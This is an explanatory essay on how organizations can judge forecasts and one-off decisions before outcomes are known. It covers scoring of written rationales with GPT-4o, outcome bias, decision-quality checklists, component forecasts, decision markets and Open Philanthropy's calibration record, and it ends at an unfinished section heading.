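Bias is how far the average judgment is from the truth, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose the right premium is $13,000. In one office, half the underwriters quote $10,000 and half quote $16,000, so the bias is zero and the noise is $3,000. In another office, everyone quotes $9,000. A noise audit of the second office would show zero noise, but its bias of $4,000 makes its average squared error almost 80% larger than the first office's.

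In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) used simulations and mathematical arguments and found that agreement is generally a sign of accuracy if people judge independently and have no shared bias. Underwriters who trained under the same manager and use the same pricing manual meet neither condition.

### Selection, early warning and change over time

These measures are more useful for choosing recruits when they correlate more strongly with accuracy. If an employer picks the top tenth of applicants on a measure with a correlation of 0.60, those applicants should be about one standard deviation more accurate than the average applicant. With a correlation of 0.27, the advantage falls to about half a standard deviation. Proxy scores also require a large group of people who forecast independently, because the consensus of a few colleagues who discuss their forecasts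 is a poor substitute for the actual outcome.

The measures can also give early warning. If someone's forecasts about a ten-year project suddenly move far from everyone else's, a manager can ask about the change long before the project ends. The person may have made a mistake or may have news that the others missed, so the score is a reason to talk to them but doesn't show that their judgment is poor.

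It is much harder to use these measures to tell whether one person's judgment is improving. A proxy score can improve because the person has learned to forecast, because the consensus has become more accurate or because the person has started copying it. Reasoning test scores can rise with practice. Setti and colleagues found that the properties of their forecasting questions were fairly stable over a month. This helps in comparing scores from different dates, but it doesn't show that people whose scores rise become better forecasters. Repeated noise audits can show that a team has become more consistent, but the team may have converged on the wrong answer.

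Measuring change still requires outcomes, but these can be short-term ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in Tetlock's study of political experts, short-term and long-term performance correlated at 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. People who forecast demand for a factory's products in 2040 can also forecast next year's orders, prices and construction delays, and their employer can score those forecasts every year.

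## Can the quality of written reasoning be scored?

Most organizations judge reasoning by reading the written explanation, which is available as soon as the forecast is. For example, an investment committee reads the argument behind a recommendation, and an official reads the memo behind an intelligence estimate. This works only if readers can tell sound reasoning from persuasive writing.

### Do readers know what helps them?

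In *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017) had one group of Good Judgment Project volunteers explain their forecasts and another group read the explanations as anonymous tips. The readers rated each tip's usefulness from 1 to 5 and could then change their own forecasts. The researchers could therefore see which tips readers found useful, which led them to revise their forecasts, and which revisions made the forecasts more accurate.

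Readers were more likely to change their forecasts after tips they rated highly, with a correlation of 0.45. But the correlation between a tip's rating and whether the change helped was only 0.01. Longer tips tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.59, but length had almost no correlation with the benefit to readers (0.02).

Luck explains part of this, because many tips led only one reader to change a forecast. Still, some tips were better than others. Schwartz and colleagues trained a statistical model on the wording of the tips and tested it on 500 tips that had each led to more than three changes. Its predictions correlated at 0.21 with how much the tips improved forecasts. Readers favored tips with news articles, quotations and numbers, but words such as "unlikely" and "though" were more common in the tips that improved forecasts.

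### Earlier ways of scoring a text

Since the 1960s, psychologists have scored texts by hand for integrative complexity, on a scale from 1 to 7. A text that recognizes only one point of view gets a low score, and one that weighs several and connects them in its conclusion gets a high score. Experiments that raised people's integrative complexity also tended to reduce their overconfidence. Scoring by hand is slow, so researchers later wrote software to score texts automatically.

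Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, applied such software to forecasters' written reasons, or rationales, from two sets of tournaments. They also trained a program to detect comparison classes, meaning groups of similar past cases. In one example, forecasters had to predict whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention and didn't use a comparison class, while another used one by pointing out that the last such launch had been in 2017.

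The researchers averaged each person's scores and compared them with that person's accuracy:

| Feature of the rationales | Correlation with accuracy, 485 paid online workers | Correlation with accuracy, Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Integrative complexity | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Weighing of conflicting views | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Use of comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Among the paid workers, the amount written correlated with accuracy at 0.12, and the number of reasons given for the same conclusion at 0.11. In the project's last year, forecasters also ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. Their ticks correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the program's scoring of their written reasoning.

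Word-count software takes a simpler approach, counting how often a text uses words from lists such as "tentative" or "focused on the past". Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, applied such counts and other text analysis to 55,099 forecasts from Good Judgment Open. Their models distinguished the most accurate forecasters from the least accurate about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The accurate forecasters wrote more, referred more to the past and used more uncertain language.

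Zong and colleagues also used their models to rank people by the first rationale each had written. Of the 100 people ranked highest, 64 to 67 belonged to the more accurate half. Ranking people by the score of their first forecast, which required waiting for the outcome, put 62 people from that half in the top 100.

Uncertain language was instead a sign of lower accuracy in notes by 19 financial analysts forecasting company earnings. The result probably differs because the researchers compared each analyst's notes with that analyst's other notes. People may be right more often when they feel sure, even if the best forecasters express more doubt overall. A manager who rewarded cautious wording everywhere would be applying a finding about differences between people to individual forecasts.

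Intelligence agencies use written standards for the quality of analysis. Under the US standards, for example, analysts should describe the reliability of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. A report can meet all of these standards and still reach the wrong conclusion.

The Good Judgment Project tried something similar when it told some volunteers that it would judge them by how well their rationales followed the guidelines from its training course. In the fourth year, trained people working alone wrote an average of 62 words under this rule and 46 without it, but were no more accurate. Trained teams also wrote more under the rule but were no more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues estimated that, across all four years, the rule had a small positive effect, less than half that of the training itself.

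### Sixty patterns scored by a language model

Language models can recognize a line of argument even when it contains none of the expected words. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used this ability to score what they call explanation quality markers. These are sixty patterns of reasoning, most of which they expected to go with either better or worse forecasts. Four examples are:

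| Pattern | What the model looks for | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical reasoning | The forecaster uses past events or data, for example to work out a base rate | Better |
| Timing | The forecaster takes into account how much time is left | Better |
| Confirmation bias | The forecaster favors one outcome and presents only evidence for it | Worse |
| Simplification bias | The forecaster reduces a complicated situation to a simple story | Worse |

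In one example of the timing pattern, a forecaster in December 2013 gave a 2% chance that six-country talks with North Korea would resume by the end of the year, partly because time was running out.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read each question, forecast and rationale. It scored each pattern 0 if it was absent, 1 if the evidence was partial or mixed, and 2 if it was clearly present. This cost less than a cent per rationale. The researchers then dropped ten patterns that hardly ever appeared and fitted a statistical model that combined the rest into one number, giving no weight to patterns that did not help. They fitted the weights on four fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every fifth.

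The test used 55,463 forecasts from the ACE tournament, each with a rationale of at least ten words. For single forecasts, the researchers measured accuracy by subtracting the forecast's Brier score from that of the median of up to 11 preceding forecasts. For forecasters, they averaged standardized scores over a season and included only people with at least ten rationales. The correlations with accuracy were:

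| | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty markers | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older text methods combined | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The older methods included the comparison-class program, the complexity software and a large set of word counts. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, so they could not choose the most flattering one afterwards. They had also correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 34 of the 36 patterns that were clearly linked to forecasters' accuracy.

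Agreement between the rationale and the stated probability had the largest positive weight for single forecasts, and extreme confidence had the largest negative weight. Statistical reasoning, the method that training courses emphasize most, appeared in only 19% of rationales, while causal reasoning appeared in 77%.

### What a correlation of 0.19 means for one memo

Suppose a manager has two memos by different people and trusts the one with the higher marker score. If scores and accuracy roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.19 means the manager will pick the more accurate forecast about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, so it would be a poor reason to reject any particular memo.

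No measure could predict the accuracy of a single forecast very well, because luck affects each outcome so much. Even forecasters' accuracy in the previous season, usually the best guide, correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of their single forecasts.

The score is more useful for sorting a large set of forecasts. When Karvetski and colleagues divided the forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score, the lowest group's Brier score was 0.13 worse than the crowd's, while the third-lowest group's was 0.04 worse. Accuracy improved very little in the groups above that. A manager with 90 memos could reasonably return the ten lowest-scoring ones to their writers for another look, but could not use the scores to find the ten best.

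The correlation is much higher for forecasters (0.51) than for single rationales because averaging over many rationales cancels much of the luck. The same rough calculation now gives a 67% chance of picking the better of two forecasters.

### Comparison with a track record

The researchers also fitted the weights on one season and tested them on the next, alongside other signs of skill. The average correlations with accuracy were:

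| Information used | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Size of forecast updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Older text methods | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Length of rationales | 0.03 | 0.30 |

A track record is clearly better for judging people, but markers in their written reasoning are available before any outcome is known. The figures for forecasters probably overstate how well both predict performance. The researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they had answered, which makes people who were accurate and consistently active look especially predictable.

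### Human raters and the length of a text

Karvetski and colleagues analyzed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales from the exercise in which volunteers had rated tips. Readers had used a five-point scale based on the project's reasoning guidelines. For single forecasts, the average rating had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the markers. Across forecasters, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.50, but only 141 people had enough rated rationales, and chance could explain that difference.

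Readers also disagreed with each other. Among pairs who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average correlation between their ratings was 0.33. If an organization asked one of these readers to review a memo, the verdict would depend heavily on which reader it chose.

Readers' ratings correlated at 0.62 with length (measured as the square root of the word count), but length had almost no connection with the accuracy of a single forecast. People who usually wrote more were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.24, but this does not mean that a longer memo from the same person is better. Readers also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of inaccuracy once the other patterns were taken into account.

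The comparison was not quite fair to the readers. They saw only the text, while GPT-4o also saw the probability and could check whether the text supported it. The readers were also rating usefulness, and a long collection of facts may help someone make their own forecast even if its author drew the wrong conclusion.

In a second dataset, readers did better. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked more than 3,000 people to forecast quantities, explain their estimates and rate the helpfulness of other people's explanations. The researchers applied the weights from the ACE tournament without refitting them:

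| Correlation with accuracy | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Human ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 |

So human readers can match the markers on single forecasts, though it is unclear why they did so here and not in the ACE tournament. Their ratings still correlated at 0.53 with length.

A serious objection to the first dataset is that GPT-4o could have learned from its training data how the events of 2011 to 2015 turned out, and so found more faults in rationales for forecasts that proved wrong. This is less of a concern with the second dataset, because its questions were settled in summer 2025, long after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The correlations were only slightly weaker than in the first, though the second dataset had only 24 questions.

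### Writing to the markers

People can learn to produce the markers of good reasoning without reasoning any better. The ACE tournament offers a partial test because it assigned its training course at random. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. The trained group scored higher on five markers, including statistical reasoning and reliance on facts, but the two groups were almost equally accurate. This shows that marker scores can rise without a matching gain in accuracy, even when nobody is trying to raise them. It does not show that the course failed, since larger studies of the same course did find a benefit.

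Employees who knew that a program was scoring their memos would have a reason to try to raise their scores without reasoning better. They could add a base rate and a paragraph beginning with "however" after they had already made up their minds.

A chatbot can write a balanced, well-sourced argument for almost any probability in seconds. The ACE volunteers wrote their rationales before such tools existed, so a forecaster's carelessness usually showed in the rationale. If everyone's memos come from the same chatbot, weak memos will no longer stand out, and the markers will mostly measure the chatbot's writing.

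The scores also depend on how the organization runs the scoring. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about one pattern at a time instead of all sixty together, it gave the same score only 60% of the time. When they asked only whether the forecast and the rationale were misaligned, it scored 497 of 500 rationales as clearly misaligned. Scores are comparable only if the model and the instructions stay the same, as with an AI baseline.

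### From tournament comments to board papers

Half of the ACE rationales had 35 words or fewer. Each explained one probability for one defined event, and its author gained nothing if readers agreed with it. A board paper may run to twenty pages, go through several editors and argue for a project that its authors want to run. It often contains no probability, so the most heavily weighted pattern, agreement between forecast and rationale, would be impossible to score.

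Patterns can also mean something different in a new setting, as uncertain language did in the financial analysts' notes. Zong and colleagues did not check whether their models treated men and women alike, and they warn against using the models for decisions that affect careers.

A company can test the markers on its own papers by scoring those whose forecasts have already settled. If the true correlation is 0.19, the company would need about 110 unrelated forecasts for a correlation of that size to equal two standard errors, and about twice as many for an 80% chance of detecting it. The company would have to repeat the test when its staff changed how they write, for example by drafting with AI.

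## How can a decision that happens only once be judged?

A board paper is usually a proposal for something the company will do only once, such as buying a particular competitor. Weather forecasters can compare their next-day forecasts with the weather on hundreds of mornings, but a merger, a war or the hiring of a chief executive has a single outcome and cannot be repeated.

Even that one outcome is hard to interpret because, as Walls (2016) points out in *What's a Good Decision*, we see only the results of the option we chose and can't tell whether another would have been better. A company whose shares fall 20% after a merger might have lost 30% without it. Choosing an option also affects how well it turns out. A sales director whom the chief executive fought to hire may get the best accounts and a patient boss, which the runner-up would not have had. Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that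 people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high, so confidence in a project may help it succeed.

One outcome still provides a little evidence. Suppose good decision-makers succeed with 60% of their acquisitions and poor ones with 40%, and a board thinks its new chief executive is equally likely to be either. After one failed acquisition, the chance that the executive is good falls from 50% to 40%, which justifies a closer look but not dismissal.

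### Outcome bias

People tend to judge a decision by its outcome even when the outcome provides no evidence of the decision's quality. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both cases.

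Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this by showing each of 692 people only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should affect how people rate decisions. Seven said no, but outcomes affected their own ratings. In a later study, most people thought outcomes should count. Among the 44 who did not, decisions that turned out well still scored 0.75 higher.

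Readers may have suspected that a physician whose patient died had overlooked something. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey used bets on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing to overlook. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The outcome of the option he rejected also affected the ratings. Students rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won.

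In their last experiment, the bias led students to favor the worse decision-maker. Students imagined a classmate drawing cards for both of them, with each red card winning them $20 apiece. The classmate first drew from a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests the mystery deck has few red cards, but not after a red one. Yet when both cards were red, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. When both were black, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

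Baron and Hershey still give outcomes some weight in judging decisions. A bad result is fair evidence against a decision if the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, which is why governments investigate space shuttle accidents but seldom investigate policies that turn out well. An outcome can also improve estimates for similar decisions later, as a black card does for the mystery deck. But the more a reviewer knows about the information available at the time, the less the outcome should affect the reviewer's judgment.

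A decision record is a note, written when someone makes a decision, that lists the options, reasons, forecasts and expected results. It gives the reviewer information for judging the decision and protects the review from hindsight bias.

### Judging the decision as it stood

Decision analysis uses probabilities and explicit values to recommend choices, and its practitioners judge a decision by how people made it. Training's *The Art and Science of Making a Good Decision* credits the idea of "decision quality" to Howard, an early leader of the field. It gives the example of an investor who decides badly, choosing a property by throwing a dart at a map, but happens to make a large profit. Howard acknowledged in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that the discipline had not become commonplace, even for very important decisions.

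Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2024), in *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*, list six requirements. For an acquisition, a reviewer could check them with questions like these:

| Requirement | Question about the acquisition |
|---|---|
| Appropriate frame | Was the question "Should we buy this firm?" or "How should we enter this market?" |
| Creative alternatives | Did anyone seriously consider a partnership, or another firm? |
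| Relevant and reliable information | Did the revenue figures come from someone with no stake in the sale? |
| Clear values and tradeoffs | How much profit would the company give up to grow faster? |
| Sound reasoning | Does the recommendation follow from the estimates? |
| Commitment to action | Did the people who would have to combine the two firms take part? |

Spetzler and colleagues compare the parts of a decision to links in a chain, because a decision can be no better than its weakest part. Excellent financial analysis doesn't help a company that is considering the wrong firm.

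Spetzler and colleagues describe a Canadian oil company that used a decision procedure they had developed. The company's engineers had a new way to extract heavy oil from deep underground, and management kept rejecting their proposal for a project that included a refinery on a remote site. When management insisted on seeing alternatives, the analysis showed that the company would gain most by extracting the oil and paying others to refine it. The example shows how a review can improve a proposal, but the gain was only an estimate, and Spetzler and colleagues do not report how the project turned out.

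*Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide from the National Academies, which advise the US government, takes the same view, drawing on the experience of transportation officials. Its example is poker, where the right play is the one most likely to win, even if its chance is only 51%. Players have a disparaging word, "resulting", for judging a play by whether it won. But a board that makes one large acquisition can't prove that its way of deciding works, as good poker players can by showing a profit over thousands of hands.

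### Can a checklist be satisfied by poor thinking?

Spetzler and colleagues say that a requirement has reached 100% when decision-makers are satisfied that more effort would not be worth the time or expense. Overconfident people will reach that point first. A team can also list three alternatives when it intends to pick the first, or invite a critic it plans to ignore. Lovallo and Sibony warn in McKinsey Quarterly's *The case for behavioral strategy* that it is very easy to stage a debate to justify a decision the chief executive has already made.

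Having someone else do the checking helps. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony write in the Harvard Business Review (2011) that, in their experience, knowing about biases has done little to improve business decisions. They offer 12 questions for executives reviewing a team's recommendation. An outside reviewer can still mistake a persuasive memo for a well-reasoned one, as the readers of forecasters' explanations did.

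So it matters whether ratings of the process predict results. SHRM-SIOP's *Evidence-Based Strategies to Improve Workplace Decisions* (2024) cites an estimate that more than half of firms' major decisions fail, and says that studies often trace the failures to a poor decision process. Neither point shows that process ratings predict results. A decision can be good even if it will probably fail, like the launch that was worth trying at a 20% chance of success. Studies of failures alone can't show that the process was to blame, because successful decisions may have involved the same shortcuts.

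Lovallo and Sibony (2010) studied successes as well as failures by asking managers about 1,048 major decisions from the previous five years, such as acquisitions and new products. The managers reported how far they had followed 17 practices. Eight concerned the analysis, such as building a detailed financial model, and nine concerned the process, such as discussing views that contradicted the senior leader's. The managers also rated the results for revenue, profitability, market share and productivity.

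Process accounted for 53% of the differences in results that the statistical model could explain, industry and company characteristics for 39%, and analysis for 8%. Lovallo and Sibony concluded that process mattered six times as much as analysis. The difference appears smaller in the financial returns, which were available for 673 of the decisions. Returns were 6.9 percentage points higher for the quarter of decisions with the best process than for the quarter with the worst, and the same comparison for analysis showed a difference of 5.3 points.

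The survey's main weakness is that the same managers described the process and rated the results, already knowing how things had turned out. A manager whose product had succeeded might remember the debate as franker than it was. Lovallo and Sibony tried to reduce this bias by asking about results only at the end of the survey, but the managers knew the results from the start. Successful companies may also have more time and money for careful discussion. The survey is therefore weak evidence that a better process causes better results.

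A company could run a stronger test by having outsiders rate its decision records before the results are known, then comparing the ratings with the results. If the true correlation were about 0.2, as it was for the reasoning markers and single forecasts, the company would again need about 200 unrelated cases for a good chance of detecting it. A company that makes 20 major decisions a year would need ten years to collect that many.

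### Breaking the decision into forecasts

A faster approach is to score component forecasts, which are checkable predictions about the assumptions behind the decision. According to Commoncog, Tetlock and Cerniglia propose scoring the forecasts behind investors' stock picks.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to buy a smaller software firm. The sponsor of the deal writes down eight component forecasts, and the company settles them over the next 18 months:

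| Component forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator approves the deal by June 30 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| At least nine of the ten key engineers stay for a year | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| The firm's largest customer renews its contract | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| The two billing systems are combined by March 31 | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| The firm's first-year revenue reaches $20 million | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
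| Combining the companies costs less than $4 million | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| No rival launches a cheaper product within a year | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| At least 100 existing customers buy the firm's software | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |

The Brier score is 0.194, exactly what a perfectly calibrated person would expect from these eight probabilities, so the three misses are no sign of overconfidence.

The list is also useful before anyone signs the deal. If the deal pays off only when all eight events happen, and the events are independent, its chance of paying off is 6%. A sponsor who puts the chance of success at 75% must either explain which events the deal could succeed without or reconsider the estimate.

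A company that makes 20 such decisions a year collects 160 forecasts, but they provide less evidence than 160 unrelated ones. In the example, the engineers' departure may have delayed the billing system and raised the costs, so that one piece of bad luck produced three misses. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They divide the number of answers by:

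1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of forecasts per decision, and r is the typical correlation between the scores of two forecasts for the same decision. With eight forecasts and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4. The 160 forecasts then provide as much information as about 67 independent ones. Other correlations give:

| Correlation within a decision | Divisor | Equivalent independent forecasts |
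|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 94 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 36 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 20 |

Forecasting more components of each decision helps little. If the company made 16 forecasts for each of 20 decisions, with a correlation of 0.2 between forecasts for the same decision, the 320 forecasts would be equivalent to 80 independent ones. Longer lists could not raise that number above 100. Forecasting eight components for each of 40 decisions would also produce 320 forecasts, but they would be equivalent to 133 independent ones. A recession that affected many deals at once would lower all these equivalents.

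Even 67 is far better than 20 verdicts of "success" or "failure", which might take years to reach and then be disputed. Within a few years, the company could tell whether its deal sponsors as a group are seriously overconfident.

However, good component scores don't prove the decision was good. The sponsor may have forecast every component well and still paid twice what the firm was worth. Sponsors can also fill the list with easy questions, or make their forecasts come true at the company's expense, for example by paying the engineers enormous bonuses to stay. Someone other than the sponsor should therefore choose some of the components, including the price assumptions.

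### Forecasts about the option not taken

The eight forecasts describe what happens if the company buys the firm. To compare its options, the company also needs conditional forecasts for the others, such as "If we build our own product instead, there is a 40% chance that it will have 100 customers by the end of next year." Once the company buys the firm, nobody can check that forecast against an outcome.

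Advisers can influence which of their forecasts count, because nobody can check a forecast about an option the company didn't choose. Suppose an adviser privately gives product A a 50% chance of success and product B a 5% chance, and the company will launch whichever gets the higher forecast. If the adviser is honest, the company launches A, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the adviser instead says 0% for A and 5% for B, the company launches B, which the adviser expects to fail, and the adviser's expected score improves to 0.0475.

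Economists have studied this problem in decision markets, a term that *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) credits to Hanson. In these markets, people bet on what would follow from each option, and a rule set in advance uses the prices to choose one. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, explain that the standard remedy is to choose partly at random, giving every option some chance. The company might launch the favorite with 90% probability and the other product with 10%. It then divides the score for whichever it launches by that probability, so a score for the less likely product is multiplied by ten. On average, both forecasts then count equally whatever the adviser says, so the adviser gains nothing by lying.

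The drawback is that the company must sometimes launch the product it expects to fail. Making that less likely makes the scores more erratic, because the score for an option with a 1% chance of being chosen is multiplied by 100. Wang and Pfeiffer propose avoiding randomness by scoring advisers on something the company can observe whichever option it takes. For example, it could run a private customer trial, ask the advisers to predict the result, and then choose freely. This worked well in their simulations, but the simulated advisers learned over many rounds, which a one-off decision doesn't allow. The method also doesn't cover advisers who want a particular option for reasons of their own, such as keeping their jobs.

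Random choice is most practical when two options look about equally good, because little is lost by picking either. Suppose a company is filling 50 jobs, and for each one its interviewers slightly prefer one candidate to the runner-up. If the company flips a coin to choose between them, it can compare about 25 favorites with about 25 runners-up, and score its forecasts about people it would normally have turned away. If about 60% of hires work out, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so with 50 jobs the company could detect only a very large advantage for the favorites.

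Sometimes an outside event shows how the rejected option would have turned out. In 1979 the Texas legislature forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had first rejected largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) reports that these students did about as well as the others. The school had been confident in its interviews, and without the legislature it would never have seen how the rejected applicants performed.

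A merger can be judged by comparing the company that won the takeover contest with those that lost. In *Winning by Losing* (2012), Malmendier, Moretti and Peters studied US contests in which at least two companies had bid for the same target. The losers' later results give a rough estimate of how the winners would have done without the merger. For three years before the contests, the shares of the 112 winners and 121 losers had moved closely together. Over the next three years, the winners' shares did 24% worse. The stock market's first reaction to the bids, a common way to judge a merger, did not predict this gap.

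That is strong evidence about contested mergers in general, but it can't show whether any one of them was a mistake, because too much else happens to two companies in three years. It also provides little evidence about mergers with a single bidder.

Most employers can at least follow the later careers of candidates they rejected, and investors can track the companies they passed over. This evidence is weaker than the Houston comparison, because a candidate who thrives elsewhere might have struggled in the job they didn't get. It can also mislead, since the students in the roulette experiment rated a sensible choice lower when the rejected option would have won. Reviewers should therefore compare whole groups of rejected candidates rather than dwell on the one who became famous.

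### Goals, options and missing questions

A perfect forecaster can still pursue the wrong goal. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) imagine the trial of someone who carefully planned a terrible crime. The prosecutor calls the defendant rational because the plan was efficient, and the defense replies that only an irrational person would want to commit such a crime. Scores measure only rationality in the prosecutor's sense, which is how efficiently someone pursues a goal. Even a company that only wants to maximize profit has to choose between profit this year and profit over ten years, and no outcome can prove that choice right.

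Inventing a new option also doesn't improve a person's forecast score. Spetzler and colleagues describe a team at a multinational that was afraid to show its bosses a strategy it considered "too crazy". When the team finally did, analysis put the strategy's potential value at four times that of any other option. A colleague who had perfectly forecast the results of the more timid strategies would have had a better Brier score but contributed much less.

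The hardest ability to measure may be noticing a question that nobody has asked. If a lawsuit over the software firm's patents ruins the deal, and none of the eight component forecasts covered that possibility, the sponsor's score won't suffer. A company can get a rough idea of such gaps by listing the events that mattered most to each decision and counting how many appeared in the decision record. Because the count depends on someone's opinion of what mattered and includes freak events that people couldn't reasonably have foreseen, it is better for improving the next set of forecast questions than for grading the people who wrote the last one.

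### One record for unlike decisions

A senior executive might make four acquisitions, ten important hires and six product launches in five years. No group is large enough to judge alone, which is the main reason to combine them into one record. The poker argument also supports combining them, because a player who keeps taking good odds should come out ahead over many hands, even though no two are quite the same. The outcomes of different kinds of decisions also tend to share fewer causes, so each forecast adds more information than another forecast about the same deal would.

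The argument against a combined score is that it may not describe any real ability. Tetlock's political experts showed only a moderate correlation between their performance inside and outside their specialties, and companies regularly promote people with excellent records into jobs that need different skills, where they fail. Questions also vary in difficulty, so an executive who mostly hires would look better than one who mostly buys companies if hires were easier to predict. A plain average gives a junior hire the same weight as a billion-dollar merger.

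Differences in difficulty between decisions affect calibration less than they affect the Brier score, because events forecast at 80% should happen 80% of the time, whether the forecasts are about hires or lawsuits. A company can therefore reasonably combine an executive's forecasts to check for general overconfidence, but it should not use the combined Brier score to rank executives who faced different decisions.

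An organization should check calibration separately for each type of decision once it has enough forecasts. Suppose an executive gave an 80% chance to each of 60 independent events and 48 of them happened, so the executive's calibration looks perfect. But 28 of the 30 forecasts about hires came true, compared with only 20 of the 30 about acquisitions. That difference is 2.6 times its standard error, so it is probably not luck. The executive should be more confident about hires and less confident about acquisitions, although the combined record gave no reason to change either.

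## What have organizations learned from scoring their own forecasts?

Organizations that score their own forecasts tend to find specific faults, such as a tax estimate that is usually too low or employees expecting too many projects to finish on time. Several have changed their methods as a result, but there is much less evidence that their decisions improved.

### Predictions attached to grants

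Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, often can't tell how much good its grants do, but it can at least check whether the predictions its staff made when recommending them came true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, wrote that staff had recently begun making such forecasts, at first without much effort to make them measurable. The organization also hired developers to build an app for practicing calibration.

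*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how the system worked six years later. Each internal write-up recommending a grant has an optional table for predictions. The investigator, the staff member responsible for the grant, enters a probability, an event and a date, and leaves a column blank for the result. One prediction was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 1, 2018. Another was a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider the grantee's work "very good" after two years.

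Once the organization approves the grant, the predictions go into a database. The investigator later marks each one true, false or not assessed, usually when the grant comes up for renewal. On March 16, 2022, the database contained:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Not yet due | 1,448 |
| No end date | 57 |
| Due, and marked true or false | 743 |
| Due, but marked "not assessed" | 115 |
| Due, but not yet marked | 487 |
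| **Total** | **2,850** |

Nobody can mark a prediction false if it has no end date. Investigators left other predictions unassessed because their wording was vague, checking would have taken too long, or the grant never went ahead.

The 743 settled predictions came true at these rates:

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| Over 10%, up to 20% | 42 | 24% |
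| Over 20%, up to 30% | 73 | 27% |
| Over 30%, up to 40% | 60 | 40% |
| Over 40%, up to 50% | 151 | 46% |
| Over 50%, up to 60% | 100 | 64% |
| Over 60%, up to 70% | 130 | 66% |
| Over 70%, up to 80% | 94 | 69% |
| Over 80%, up to 90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

Prieto concluded that the organization was reasonably well calibrated but overconfident above 90%, and advised the typical investigator to lower predictions that feel almost certain. That advice depends on three misses in eight predictions. If the eight averaged 95%, a well-calibrated group would miss three or more only about 0.6% of the time. But the chance that at least one of ten rows would look that bad is nearly 6%, and the three misses may have had a common cause.

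The investigators' Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.250 for always saying 50%. Their discrimination was 0.037, about 15% of the uncertainty in the questions, while the Canadian intelligence analysts achieved 76%. Miscalibration added only about 0.004 to the score (0.217 − 0.250 + 0.037), so even perfect calibration would have improved it only to 0.213. To improve it much more, the investigators would have to get better at telling which grants would meet their goals.

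Muehlhauser attributed the poor discrimination to how little research investigators did for each prediction, most of which they made in seconds or minutes. Prieto was not sure that spending longer would be worth it, since investigators have many other duties.

### Why the long-range predictions did no worse

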